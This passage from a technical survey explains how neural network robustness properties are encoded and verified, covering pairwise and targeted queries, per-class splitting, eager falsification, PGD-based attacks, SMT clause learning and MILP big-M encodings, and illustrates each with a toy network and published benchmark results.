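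A targeted query is still a single polytope, so it needs no "or", but it takes more work because the solver must show that m − 1 inequalities cannot all hold at once. It makes sense to run the pairwise query first, since UNSAT there already proves that the network never predicts class t. If the answer is SAT, the user can run the network on the returned input. If class t has the highest logit there, the targeted query is also satisfiable. The targeted query needs to be run only if another class has the highest logit.

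### When only some confusions matter

Targeted queries are the right choice when some mistakes are dangerous and others are tolerable. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a traffic-light classifier in an autonomous car. It must never mistake green for red or red for green, but mistaking green for yellow may be acceptable. Suppose the light is green and the logits for green, red and yellow are (5, 6, 7). This output satisfies the pairwise query for red because red outscores green, even though the network reports yellow, which is a tolerable mistake. The targeted query for red correctly excludes this output.

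Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, record such judgements in a cost matrix, with one row for each true class and one column for each class the network might predict. An entry is positive if that confusion is harmful and zero otherwise. Their example is malware detection, where classifying a malicious program as benign is worse than the reverse. An input needs a proof only against the classes with positive entries in the row for its true class. If a row contains only zeros, inputs of that class need no proof, and *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) calls the class "non-sensitive".

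Zhang and Evans also changed the training procedure so that it penalises only the costly confusions. On two standard image datasets, they report far fewer inputs without a proof against these confusions than under training for overall robustness, with about the same accuracy. The certificate is a lower bound on the margin between the true class and each costly class. A positive bound is a valid proof, but the measure is stricter than its purpose requires, because it counts as failures both the green light above and inputs for which the bound was merely too loose. With graded costs, the measure adds up, for each input, the costs of all the classes without a proof, so the resulting "robust cost" may overstate the harm an attacker could do.

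The same idea applies to properties that are not tied to one reference input. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) includes a targeted definition for cases where designers permit some changes of class. When they permit several labels, the unsafe set consists of several polytopes.

### What a partial result proves

Untargeted robustness implies every pairwise and targeted guarantee on the same region, but establishing it from those guarantees requires one for each of the m − 1 competing classes. A proof that the prediction cannot change to one class does not rule out a change to another, so *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) treats targeted robustness as a relaxed condition, useful when resources are limited.

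The toy network is not robust at radius 0.4, because class 2 wins at (1, 0.4). But class 1's margin over class 3 never drops below 0.2 within this radius, so the network never predicts class 3 there. Class 2 first catches up with class 1 at radius 0.25, and class 3 does so at 0.5. The smaller radius determines untargeted robustness. Katz and colleagues suggest finding such a limit by binary search, which works because a larger box contains every smaller one around the same input.

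If the query for one competing class returns SAT, the untargeted property fails, whatever the results for the other classes. This doesn't show which other classes the network can reach, so a user with a cost matrix still has to check the remaining dangerous classes.

If the verifier proves every pairwise query except the one for class s, where it times out, then every other competitor scores below class c throughout P. Only class s can then reach the logit of class c, so any violation must have class s at the top. The pairwise and targeted queries for class s therefore have the same answer. If confusing class c with class s is harmless, the unfinished query may not matter.

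Gopinath and colleagues obtained many partial results of this kind. They grouped labelled inputs into clusters whose members all had the same label, and took as each region the points within the average distance from the cluster's centre. They then ran one pairwise query per competing label, with a limit of 12 hours per cluster. For one ACAS Xu network they checked the 40 densest clusters. The outcomes they list cover 36:

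| Outcome | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proof against every competing advisory | 18 |
| Proof against some advisories, timeout on the rest | 9 |
| Timeout on every advisory | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

The nine partly proved clusters are still guaranteed against specific wrong advisories, which a single yes-or-no result would not have shown. Partial results were much less useful on MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits. In eight of the ten clusters, the tool found a counterexample for each of the nine competing digits. In the other two, it found one for every competing digit except the lowest-scoring, and safety from one digit in nine is little evidence that the network is robust.

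### Which label the query protects

Every robustness query contains a fixed class c, which can be the class the network predicts at the reference input or the true label from the dataset. Katz and colleagues use the network's prediction. Zhang and Evans use the true label, as does *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018), which covers networks whose weights and activations are almost all −1 or 1.

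The two choices give the same query when the network classifies the reference input correctly. Otherwise they can give opposite answers, because using the true label tests correctness as well as stability. Suppose the true class of the toy input (1, 0) is class 2, so the network misclassifies it. With c = 2, the unsafe set is "y1 ≥ y2 or y3 ≥ y2", and the reference input itself is a counterexample at every radius, including 0. With c = 1 and radius 0.2, the query is unsatisfiable. That answer is correct, but it proves only that the network makes the same mistake throughout the box.

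Reported success rates depend on whether a query uses the network's prediction or the true label as the reference, because a wrong prediction that does not change within the tested region counts as a success under the first convention and a failure under the second. Many experiments avoid the question by removing misclassified inputs. *From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026) combined 11 networks, 100 images and 8 radii into 8,800 queries, then dropped 304 because the network's prediction differed from the true label. These came from 38 pairs of a network and an image, each tested at all 8 radii. Both conventions agree on the remaining 8,496 queries, but a robustness rate computed from them describes only images that the network classifies correctly.

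#### Networks in which the lowest score wins

ACAS Xu reverses the argmax rule. Each of its five advisories receives a score, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest one. Advisory c wins when y_c < y_t for every other t, so the negation is y_t ≤ y_c for at least one t. If "clear of conflict" is output 0, the condition in VNN-LIB 1.0 reads:

```
(assert (or (<= Y1 Y0) (<= Y2 Y0) (<= Y3 Y0) (<= Y4 Y0)))
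```

The usual highest-score form reverses the two arguments of each atom, so the forms are easy to confuse. Suppose the reference input gives the scores (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). If the author keeps c = 0 but writes the highest-score atoms, the reference input immediately satisfies the query. The author can recognize the mistake from the SAT answer because the network issues the right advisory for that input.

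The mistake is harder to notice if the author also picks c by the highest score. Then c is the advisory with score 5, which the system ranks last. UNSAT proves that this advisory stays in last place throughout P, but the system may still switch between the other four. An author can avoid both errors by multiplying all outputs by −1 before writing the query, because the lowest score becomes the highest.

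### Whether a counterexample is a mistake

A satisfiable robustness query proves that the network's label changes somewhere in P. It proves a mistake only if every input in P truly belongs to class c. Huang and colleagues include this assumption in their definition of a safe decision, but a verifier cannot check it because P is only a set of numbers.

Gopinath and colleagues asked the developers of the ACAS Xu networks about the six clusters that had counterexamples. The developers expected a valid counterexample to share three of its five inputs, the intruder's heading angle and the two aircraft speeds, with nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. The researchers therefore repeated the queries on slices of each cluster with those three values fixed. Two clusters had no counterexamples on these slices. The developers confirmed that the counterexamples in the other four were valid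 but considered them borderline cases of little importance.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with images. They call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's label for it. In one example, the verifier changes an image of a 0 until the network classifies it as a 6, and the changed image does look like a 6. The verifier made no error, because the query required the label to stay 0 and it did not.

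To judge thousands of counterexamples, they replaced the expert with a panel of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. A label counted as acceptable if at least three of the nine, or four of the thirteen, chose it. They ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 random images from each dataset, using three networks per dataset, with a radius of 0.03 for both datasets and an additional radius of 0.05 for MNIST.

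The paper gives false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but these figures match only the first network in each group at radius 0.03. Across all networks and radii, the panel accepted 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%).

They then checked the panel's judgements by hand for the first network in each group:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
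|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the panel | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, genuine errors on inspection | 13 | 4 |
| False positives that the panel missed | 44 | 27 |
| False positives after inspection | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper gives 12.86% for MNIST, which does not match its own counts or the 88.63% it reports for genuine errors. Either way, the panel missed more than half of the false positives on MNIST and about three quarters on CIFAR-10, so its false positive rates for the other networks are probably too low. The inspection is also limited, because whether a blurred digit still looks like a 0 is a matter of judgement.

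Afzal and colleagues also changed the property to let the network output any label the panel accepts for the original image. For an image that the panel reads as either 1 or 7, a counterexample must now receive a label other than 1 or 7. They reran the first MNIST network at radius 0.03 and inspected the new counterexamples by hand. False positives fell from 79 to 22, or 3.2% of the 682 remaining counterexamples.

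Few of the verdicts changed, however. The number of images with a proof of robustness rose only from 294 to 307, while the number with a genuine error rose from 616 to 660. These increases account for the 57 false positives that disappeared. For most of those 57 images, the verifier had first returned an excusable counterexample, although an inexcusable one existed in the same region.

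## Solving one query per competing class

If a verifier does not support the "or" in "y2 ≥ y1 or y3 ≥ y1", the simplest remedy is to run a separate query for each competing class and combine the answers. For a classifier with m classes, this replaces one untargeted query with m − 1 pairwise queries.

### Why the split is exact

In the untargeted query, we search for an input x in P and a competing class t that scores at least as high as class c on x. We can choose the input first and then look for a class, or choose the class first and then look for an input. Both orders cover the same input-class pairs, so they find a violation in the same cases.

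The same holds for margins. Let M_t(x) be the margin y_c − y_t on input x. The property holds exactly when the smallest margin over all inputs and all competing classes is positive, and

min over x of (min over t of M_t(x)) = min over t of (min over x of M_t(x))

The margins can be arranged in a table with a row for each input and a column for each class. The left side takes the smallest entry in each row and then the smallest of those, and the right side does the same with columns, so both equal the smallest entry in the table. The classes may reach their smallest margins on different inputs. In the toy network at radius 0.3, class 2 comes closest to class 1 at x2 = 0.3, and class 3 does so at x2 = −0.3.

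The swap works because both operations are minimums. A targeted query requires class t to beat every other class on the same input. This combines a minimum over inputs with a maximum over classes, and we cannot swap those. In the four-class version of the toy network at radius 0.4, at least one of classes 1 and 2 beats class 4 on every input in the box, but neither class does so on all inputs. We can therefore split a query at each "or" but not at an "and".

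*Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) states the equivalence as a theorem. A network is robust on a region exactly when, for each label other than the predicted one, it never assigns that label to an input in the region. The theorem uses targeted conditions, which give the same overall verdict as pairwise ones.

### The procedure and its verdicts

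A verifier that works class by class can proceed as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on every margin over P with one cheap method.
2. Drop each class whose bound is positive, because the bound already proves that the class cannot catch up with class c.
3. Put the remaining classes in order, with the likeliest violation first.
4. Solve the pairwise query for each class in turn.
5. If a query is SAT, stop and report SAT with its counterexample. If it is UNSAT, go on to the next class. If it times out, record the class and go on.
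6. After the last class, report UNSAT if every class has a proof, and "unknown" otherwise.

For the toy network at radius 0.2, interval arithmetic can serve as the fast method. Its lower bound on the margin over class 2 is −0.3, as before, so class 2 still needs a query. The margin over class 3 is h1 − h2 + 1, so its lower bound is 0.6 − 1.4 + 1 = 0.2, and the verifier drops class 3 without computing the true minimum, 0.6. The query for class 2 is UNSAT because the true minimum margin is 0.1. Every competing class is now ruled out, so the verdict is UNSAT.

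At radius 0.3, h1 and h2 lie between 0.4 and 1.6, and the interval bounds on the margins fall to −0.7 for class 2 and −0.2 for class 3. These bounds rule out neither class, so the verifier starts with class 2, which has the lower bound. The true minimum margin for class 2 is −0.1, so the query is SAT. One counterexample is (1, 0.3), with logits (2, 2.1, 0.4). The verifier stops there without running the query for class 3, which would have been UNSAT with a minimum margin of 0.4. If it had started with class 3, it would have solved both queries and reached the same verdict.

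The run continues after a timeout on one class, because a later class may still be SAT and settle the question. If none is, the verdict is "unknown", but the report should list the classes that have a proof and the best lower bound for each unresolved class. Suppose the solver in the first example had timed out on class 2. The user would still know that the network never predicts class 3 in the box, that class 2 must have the highest score in any violation, and that class 2's score never exceeds class 1's by more than 0.3.

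### Dropping and ordering classes

Dropping classes (step 2) helps most when the property holds, since every class then needs a proof. Ordering the queries (step 3) helps only when the property fails. If k of n remaining queries are SAT and the verifier takes them in random order, it solves (n − k)/(k + 1) UNSAT queries on average before it reaches a SAT one. With a single violating class, that average is four unnecessary proofs for nine queries and 49 for 99 queries. With four violating classes among nine queries, it is one.

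Among the work covered here, Guo and colleagues study the two steps most directly. Their version of this procedure, eager falsification, ranks classes by label affinity, which is computed from output bounds. For a predicted class c and a competitor t, the affinity of t is the highest value y_t might reach minus the lowest value y_c might reach. If the result is negative, t cannot win anywhere in the region and the algorithm drops it. It checks the remaining classes in order of affinity, greatest first.

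They chose this measure over ranking classes by their scores on the original image because that simpler ranking ignores the radius. For one image of a 7, the original scores ranked class 3 first. With the affinity measure, no candidate classes remained at radius 3, so the bounds alone proved robustness. At radius 5 the candidates were 3, 9 and 2, in that order, and at radius 7 seven candidates remained, with 9 ranked first.

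Affinity can fail to rule out a class that never wins. In the toy network at radius 0.2, y1 lies between 1.6 and 2.4, y2 between 0.7 and 2.3, and y3 between 0.2 and 1.8. The affinities are 2.3 − 1.6 = 0.7 for class 2 and 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2 for class 3. They rank the classes correctly, but the algorithm drops neither, although class 1 beats both throughout the box. The affinity for class 2 combines the highest y2, which occurs at x1 = 1.2, with the lowest y1, which occurs at x1 = 0.8, and no input has both. Bounding the margin as a single expression, as in step 1, avoids some of this imprecision.

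Guo and colleagues tested the procedure on eight networks with between 48 and 48,064 ReLUs, using the first 100 test images of MNIST. They added it to four verifiers, modifying each because none accepted a query about a single label, and limited each run to three hours. MIPVerify encodes the network as an optimisation problem with integer variables, Neurify refines symbolic interval bounds, and DeepZ and DeepPoly propagate geometric shapes that enclose all possible outputs. The first two are complete, though Neurify often needs a time limit in practice.

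They first tested whether the ranking predicts violations. On most networks and radii, classes near the front of the list had counterexamples more often than classes further back. But on one network at radius 3, the fourth class had more counterexamples than the first. They attributed this to loose bounds.

The paper reports a speed-up of 218 for DeepZ on a network with 5,704 ReLUs at radius 5. It defines speed-up as the ratio of the two running times minus one, so DeepZ alone took roughly 220 times as long as it did with the ranking step. But the network was robust on all 100 images at that radius, so there were no violations to find, and the ranking step's bounds had eliminated nearly all the work before DeepZ started. The largest speed-up for MIPVerify, 36.63, also came at the smallest radius, where the bounds can drop the most classes. Neurify's results better isolate the effect of ordering,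 because Neurify already drops impossible classes by itself. Its largest speed-up was 4.55.

The gains shrink as the radius grows. For DeepZ on a network with 3,604 ReLUs, the running times, including the time for ranking, were:

| Radius | Images proved robust, of 100 | Time as a share of DeepZ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4% |
| 9 | 97 | 8% |
| 15 | 89 | 51% |
| 25 | 29 | 103% |

At radius 25 the bounds are too loose to rule out many classes, and ranking the classes takes slightly more time than it saves. Guo and colleagues add that ranking helps little on networks that are easy to fool, because when almost every class has a counterexample, any order finds one quickly.

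The idea is still in use. The developers of ACT, a University of New South Wales verifier that entered VNN-COMP 2026, name eager falsification among the sources of its search design (Ladner and colleagues). ACT came tenth of thirteen, but its design also draws on several other search methods, so its ranking is not evidence of how well eager falsification works.

### One attack per class

Before starting a slow proof, a verifier can run an attack, a fast search for a counterexample that may miss one even if it exists. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline in VNN-COMP 2026, runs an attack first and uses bound propagation only if the attack fails.

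The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in P, computes how a small change in each input would affect a score called the loss, and takes a step that raises the loss. If the step leaves P, the attack moves to the nearest point in P. After many steps, it restarts from a new random point.

For an untargeted attack, a natural loss to maximize is the highest competing logit minus the logit of class c. It is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded, but taking the maximum over classes can steer the search towards the wrong class. On the toy network at radius 0.3, this loss is the larger of 2·x2 − 0.5 for class 2 and −1 − 2·x2 for class 3. The two are equal at x2 = −0.125. If the attack starts above that point, it raises x2 to 0.3 and finds the violation by class 2. If it starts below, class 3 is the closer competitor, so the attack lowers x2 to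 −0.3. It gets stuck there because class 3 still trails by 0.4 and any small step back lowers the loss. About 29% of random starts end this way, and two independent random starts both fail about 8.5% of the time.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, fix this with an attack called MultiTargeted, which uses a separate loss, y_t − y_c, for each competing class t. On the toy network, the loss for class 2 is 2·x2 − 0.5, which rises with x2 from every starting point, so a single run on it always finds the violation. The run for class 3 finds nothing and only adds computing time. The attack tests the predicted class after every step, so a run can also find a violation by a class other than its target.

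Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted, with one run per competing class, always finds the worst input if the network is linear over the whole region and the region is convex. Under these conditions, every local maximum of the loss is a global one, so each run reaches the maximum for its class, and the largest of these is the overall maximum. They also sampled a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where a violation existed, the ordinary attack with two restarts found it in 96.16% of cases, or 92.39% when only one of the two competing classes could outscore the correct one. MultiTargeted found the violation every time.

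Real networks are not linear, so the guarantee does not carry over. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, MultiTargeted was stronger than the best ordinary attack with the same number of steps, reducing accuracy to 44.05% and 53.07% compared with 44.51% and 53.70%. On an MNIST network the ordinary attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21% compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues measured how the gradients varied around test images and found that this MNIST network was much further from linear than the CIFAR-10 ones. On such a network, adding restarts helps more than improving the loss.

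A difference of half a percentage point is about one image in 200. On each such image, the weaker attack misses a violation and leaves the verifier's solver to look for it by exhaustive search. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also finds that no single loss is reliable. The margin loss was the best on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Mixing the two in one run lowered accuracy by a further 1.05 percentage points on average.

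One run per class takes too much computation when there are many classes, so Gowal and colleagues also tried attacking only the highest-scoring competitors. On three ImageNet networks, targeting two classes was enough to beat the ordinary attack with the same amount of computation. A verifier already has its list of targets after step 2, since only the classes that step 2 doesn't rule out can have a violation.

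### Time limits and parallel runs

With ten classes there are at most nine queries, but in VNN-COMP 2026 the CIFAR-100 benchmark has 100 classes and the TinyImageNet benchmark has 200, so an instance can need up to 99 queries on the first and 199 on the second. Both benchmarks limit each instance to 100 seconds in total. Dividing that time equally would leave about one second per query on CIFAR-100 and half a second on TinyImageNet.

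Dropping classes early makes this workable. Suppose the fast bounds take 4 seconds and rule out all but three of the 99 classes. Each remaining class can then have 32 seconds, and if the first needs only 2 seconds, the other two can have 47 each. At least one class always remains on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, because its proposers removed every image that plain linear bound propagation could verify. They also report that only around 18% of the instances have known counterexamples. On most of the others, a verifier probably has to prove every class to score, since 98 proofs and one timeout earn zero points.

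Under that scoring rule, it is better to start with the hardest class. The class with the lowest margin bound is usually the most likely to violate the property and the slowest to prove. If the verifier fails on that class, proving the easier ones first would have taken time without changing the score.

Another way to divide the time is to use a stronger method only where a weaker one fails. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) does this for whole inputs. It first runs a linear relaxation, similar to the triangle relaxation for ReLUs. If that does not prove the input robust, it runs a semidefinite relaxation, which also tracks products of pairs of neuron values and is tighter but much slower. On one MNIST network, the cascade cut total time from 156 to 72 minutes. The share of inputs with a proof rose from 22% to 36%, because the semidefinite relaxation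 alone often failed to converge.

When a cascade of methods is applied to whole inputs, a single hard class sends all the others to the slow method as well. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, therefore apply the cascade to each competing class separately. Their procedure, CORE, tries the methods from fastest to slowest and goes on to the next class as soon as one of them gives a proof. On a fully connected MNIST network, it proved as many inputs robust as the semidefinite method alone, in up to 86.30% less time.

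CORE also stops at the first class that none of its methods can prove, and returns "uncertified". This saves time when the aim is only to count proofs, because one unproved class rules out a proof for the input. It is a poor rule for a verifier that must also find violations, because it leaves the remaining classes unsearched. All of CORE's methods are incomplete, so "uncertified" may mean a real violation or just a loose bound. Guo and colleagues' algorithm instead records the failure and continues, as in step 5.

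The class queries are independent, so a verifier can also run them in parallel, as Guo and colleagues point out. An UNSAT instance then takes as long as its slowest class. If eight classes take 10 seconds each and the ninth takes 100, parallel runs cut the elapsed time from 180 seconds to 100, and more processors do not help unless they also split the ninth query. On a SAT instance, the verifier can cancel the other runs as soon as one finds a counterexample. This takes more total computation than a well-ordered sequence, which would skip some of the queries, but a bad order delays it less.

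### What one class query can pass to the next

The class queries share the network and the input region, so a verifier can reuse some work across them. It needs to compute the bounds on hidden neurons only once, because they depend only on the weights and on P. The step from the last hidden layer to the margin differs for each class. The choices that a verifier tunes to a particular margin also differ, such as which products of neuron values to track in the relaxations that Maleki, Sadig and colleagues propose.

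The branch-and-bound search tree is harder to share between queries. Elsaleh and colleagues observe that current verifiers start each query from scratch. They propose saving conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU phases that the verifier has shown to be impossible for a given query. In a later query, the verifier can use a saved conflict to discard the same branch immediately. They prove that this is sound when the later query refines the earlier one, meaning that its input region and unsafe set both lie inside those of the earlier query.

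Queries for two different classes generally fail this condition. Their input regions are equal, but neither of the half-spaces y2 ≥ y1 and y3 ≥ y1 contains the other. In the toy network at radius 1, y2 ≥ y1 requires h1 ≥ h2 + 0.5, which is impossible when the first ReLU is inactive, because h1 is then 0. "First ReLU inactive" is therefore a conflict for class 2. If the verifier reused this conflict for class 3, it would discard the branch that contains the input (0.2, −0.9). The logits there are (1.1, −0.5, 1.2), so class 3 wins and the input is a real violation.

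Some conflicts do carry over to other classes. The two ReLUs can both be inactive only if x1 is negative, and x1 is never negative in this box. That conflict follows from the region alone, so it holds for every class. The refinement rule covers this case because each class query refines the query that allows every output. The same reasoning applies to cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that some verifiers add to tighten a relaxation. An inequality that holds for the network throughout P is valid for every class, while one that also relies on y2 ≥ y1 is valid only for class 2.

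Elsaleh and colleagues tested their method on three tasks, none of which moves from one competing class to another, and the earlier work they review mostly deals with networks that change between queries. Their gains come from shrinking input regions. When they searched for the largest safe radius around each of 1,000 MNIST images, reusing conflicts from larger radii cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of images solved from 160 to 185. When they split hard regions into smaller ones, reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. A class-by-class verifier can reuse conflicts from larger radii within each class because, for example, the query for class 2 at radius 0.3 is a refinement of the query for class 2 at radius 0.4.

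## Solving all competing classes in one query

Running one query per class repeats much of the search, and most conflicts found for one class don't help with the next. A verifier that accepts "or" can instead search for a violation by any class using the single condition "y2 ≥ y1 or y3 ≥ y1". The choice of class then becomes a case split in a satisfiability solver, an integer variable in an optimisation problem, or a row in a matrix of margins.

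The toy network has no unstable ReLUs at radius 0.2 around (1, 0), so the examples that need them use a box of the same radius around (0.3, 0), called the shifted box below. In this box, x1 runs from 0.1 to 0.5 and x2 from −0.2 to 0.2, so both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 run from −0.1 to 0.7. The logits at its centre are (0.6, 0.1, −0.4). Class 1 has the highest logit throughout the box, and its smallest margins are again 0.1 over class 2 and 0.6 over class 3.

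### A case split beside the ReLU splits

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a satisfiability solver, which assigns true or false to a set of variables, with a theory solver, which checks whether the corresponding inequalities can all hold at once. If they cannot, the SMT solver records the combination as a conflict and backtracks. This loop is called DPLL(T). For the toy network, let a1 and a2 mean that the first and second ReLU are active, o2 that y2 ≥ y1, and o3 that y3 ≥ y1. The output condition is then the clause "o2 or o3".

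Suppose the solver branches on the output first, on the shifted box:

1. It sets o2 to true, which requires h1 ≥ h2 + 0.5.
2. The theory solver replaces each unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation, so h1 is at most 0.875·(x1 + x2 + 0.1), and h2 is at least 0 and at least x1 − x2. Under these limits h1 − h2 never exceeds 0.4375, which it reaches at the input (0.2, 0.2). The solver learns "not o2".
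3. The clause "o2 or o3" now forces o3, which requires h2 ≥ h1 + 1. By symmetry h2 − h1 never exceeds 0.4375 either, so this also fails.
4. No choice remains to be reversed, and the answer is UNSAT.

The proof takes two checks and no ReLU splits. If the solver instead splits on the ReLUs first, and leaves the "or" out of its linear relaxation until it splits on that too, the proof takes seven checks. Three combinations of ReLU phases occur in the box, and each needs one check per competing class. The seventh check rules out the fourth combination, with both ReLUs inactive, which cannot occur because x1 is at least 0.1.

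Branching on the output first works well here because choosing a class gives the theory solver another linear inequality. Ehlers uses this effect by adding the negated property to the linear program that bounds the neurons, which tightens the bounds. At radius 1 around (1, 0), for example, y2 ≥ y1 fixes the first ReLU as active, so the solver doesn't need to split on it. An undivided "or" is not a linear inequality, so it cannot tighten the bounds in this way.

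Splitting on ReLUs before the output can be better when many classes remain. If the proofs for 99 classes all need a split on the same ReLU, an output-first search repeats that split 99 times. If the solver splits on the ReLU first, it recomputes the bounds once in each half, and the new bounds may rule out most of the classes together. A solver can also combine the two orders by checking the margin bounds at every step and splitting on the output once only a few classes are left.

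Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, accepts such conditions directly. According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), its SMT solver can split constraints in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "and"s of linear inequalities, and its proof module can certify them. Before the search, Marabou introduces extra variables so that each split only changes a bound on a variable. In the toy network these would be d2 = y1 − y2 and d3 = y1 − y3, and the two branches would be d2 ≤ 0 and d3 ≤ 0. Adding a new equation at each split instead would force the linear solver to recompute its internal table. Wu and colleagues found that avoiding this cut the linear solver's running time by more than half.

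By default, Marabou splits on the constraint with the largest estimated effect on a cost function, which adds up how far the current values are from satisfying the ReLUs and similar constraints. Wu and colleagues do not explain where an output disjunction falls in this order, so it is unclear from their paper whether Marabou tends to choose the class early or late.

#### Which conflicts carry over

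A joint query can safely keep a conflict that holds for only one class. At radius 1 around (1, 0), an inactive first ReLU rules out class 2 but not class 3, so the solver stores the clause "not o2 or a1", which names the class the conflict depends on. This clause is valid throughout the search but prunes nothing where the solver is considering only class 3. On the shifted box, the clause "a1 or a2" mentions no class, so it prunes the search for both. The solver needs no special rule to distinguish the two kinds of conflict, as long as it records the output choice as a reason whenever a conflict depends on it.

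Short conflicts prune more than long ones. Ehlers's solver, Planet, shortens them by elastic filtering. It adds a slack variable to every constraint that comes from a chosen phase, which allows the constraint to be violated, and minimises the weighted sum of these variables. It then makes the constraint with the largest slack strict and repeats until no solution remains. The constraints it has made strict form the conflict. Giving the output inequality its own slack variable would also show whether a conflict depends on the class.

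NeuralSAT, which came second at VNN-COMP 2025 and fourth in 2026, uses Boolean variables only for the phases of neurons. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, leave the property to the theory solver, which checks it with bound propagation and linear programming. They illustrate this on a network with two ReLUs and one output that must never exceed 0:

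1. The initial bounds allow an output of up to 1, so the solver tries making the second ReLU inactive.
2. The output is then at most −1. The solver learns that the second ReLU must be active in any violation.
3. With that ReLU active, the output bound is 0.5, and new bounds show that the first ReLU must be active too.
4. The linear program with both ReLUs active has no solution, so the answer is UNSAT.

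A clause learned this way mentions phases but not classes. If the unsafe set covers several classes, the clause is sound only if the theory solver has refuted all of them for that combination of phases. Such conflicts are harder to reach, but each resulting clause holds for the whole query. If the theory solver has refuted only class 2, the clause can't be limited to that class because no variable represents it.

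Duong and colleagues report that clause learning, combined with restarts that clear the current choices but keep the learned clauses, increased the number of problems verified on one hard benchmark by 53%. This result measures the benefit of learning in general, not of keeping the classes together. Duong and colleagues also argue that Reluplex and Planet gave up the benefits of clause learning by moving case splits out of the satisfiability solver. That seems too strong for Planet, since Ehlers describes how it learns conflict clauses over ReLU phases, and Bunel and colleagues find conflict analysis in both Reluplex and Planet. In early 2024, Marabou's developers were still adding full clause learning.

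### The largest competing logit as an integer choice

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) consists of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the negated property as a single comparison, in which an input is a violation if the logit of the correct class is below the largest competing logit. Their inequality is strict, so a tie is not a violation. The version below uses ≥ to match Q.

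Let m be the largest competing logit. Suppose each competitor t has known bounds l_t ≤ y_t ≤ u_t, and let U_t be the largest upper bound among the other competitors. Each competitor gets a variable a_t that is 1 if class t supplies the maximum:

- m ≥ y_t for every t
- m ≤ y_t + (1 − a_t)·(U_t − l_t) for every t
- the a_t add up to 1, and each is 0 or 1
- m ≥ y_c

If a_t is 1, the first two lines give m = y_t. If a_t is 0, the right-hand side of the second line is at least U_t. When another class supplies the maximum, m cannot exceed U_t, so the line has no effect. A constant that makes an inequality have no effect like this is called a big-M.

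At radius 0.2 around (1, 0), y2 lies between 0.7 and 2.3 and y3 between 0.2 and 1.8. The constants are 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1 for class 2 and 2.3 − 0.2 = 2.1 for class 3:

```
m >= y2
m >= y3
m <= y2 + 1.1*(1 - a2)
m <= y3 + 2.1*(1 - a3)
a2 + a3 = 1,  a2 and a3 in {0, 1}
m >= y1
```

With a2 = 1, the program requires y2 ≥ y1 and therefore x2 ≥ 0.25. With a3 = 1, it requires x2 ≤ −0.5. Neither is possible in the box, so the program has no solution and the property holds.

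The same approach works for unstable ReLUs, whose input z has bounds l < 0 < u. The constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b and h ≤ z − l·(1 − b), with b equal to 0 or 1, describe the ReLU h = max(0, z) exactly. Tjeng and colleagues note that allowing b to take any value between 0 and 1 gives Ehlers's triangle.

#### What the relaxation loses

A MILP solver starts by letting every 0-or-1 variable take fractional values, and branches only if the resulting linear program has a solution. The toy program has one at the input (1, 0.2), where the logits are (2, 1.9, 0.6). With a2 = 0.75 and a3 = 0.25, both upper limits on m equal 2.175, so the relaxed program allows m to exceed y1 even though y2 and y3 are both below y1. The solver then has to branch on a2. A program for class 2 alone would be infeasible before any branching, because it contains y2 ≥ y1 as an ordinary inequality.

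A tighter encoding leaves out m and uses an upper bound M_t on each competitor's margin. It requires y1 − y_t ≤ M_t·(1 − a_t) for each competitor t, and a2 + a3 ≥ 1. At radius 0.2, M_2 = 0.9 and M_3 = 1.4. Even with fractional values, the margin inequalities limit a2 + a3 to at most 0.89, reached at x2 = 0.2. The relaxed program therefore has no solution, and the solver finishes without branching.

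#### Removing classes before the search

Tjeng and colleagues remove a competitor if its upper bound is no higher than another competitor's lower bound, because the maximum can then be computed without it. This is safe for the untargeted query even if the removed class might beat the correct one, because the other competitor would then beat the correct one too. They also remove a label if its affinity is negative, as eager falsification does. At radius 0.1 around (1, 0), y1 is at least 1.8 and y3 is at most 1.4, so class 3 is removed. Class 2 stays because y2 can reach 1.9. With only one competitor left, m equals y2 and the program needs no class variable.

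Tighter bounds eliminate more classes but take longer to compute. The verifier MIPVerify therefore starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only for bounds that could still change the encoding. It stops refining a class's bounds once another class's lower bound rules that class out. On one MNIST network at radius 0.1, this progressive method averaged 3.52 seconds per image, compared with 7.77 when the verifier went straight to linear programs.

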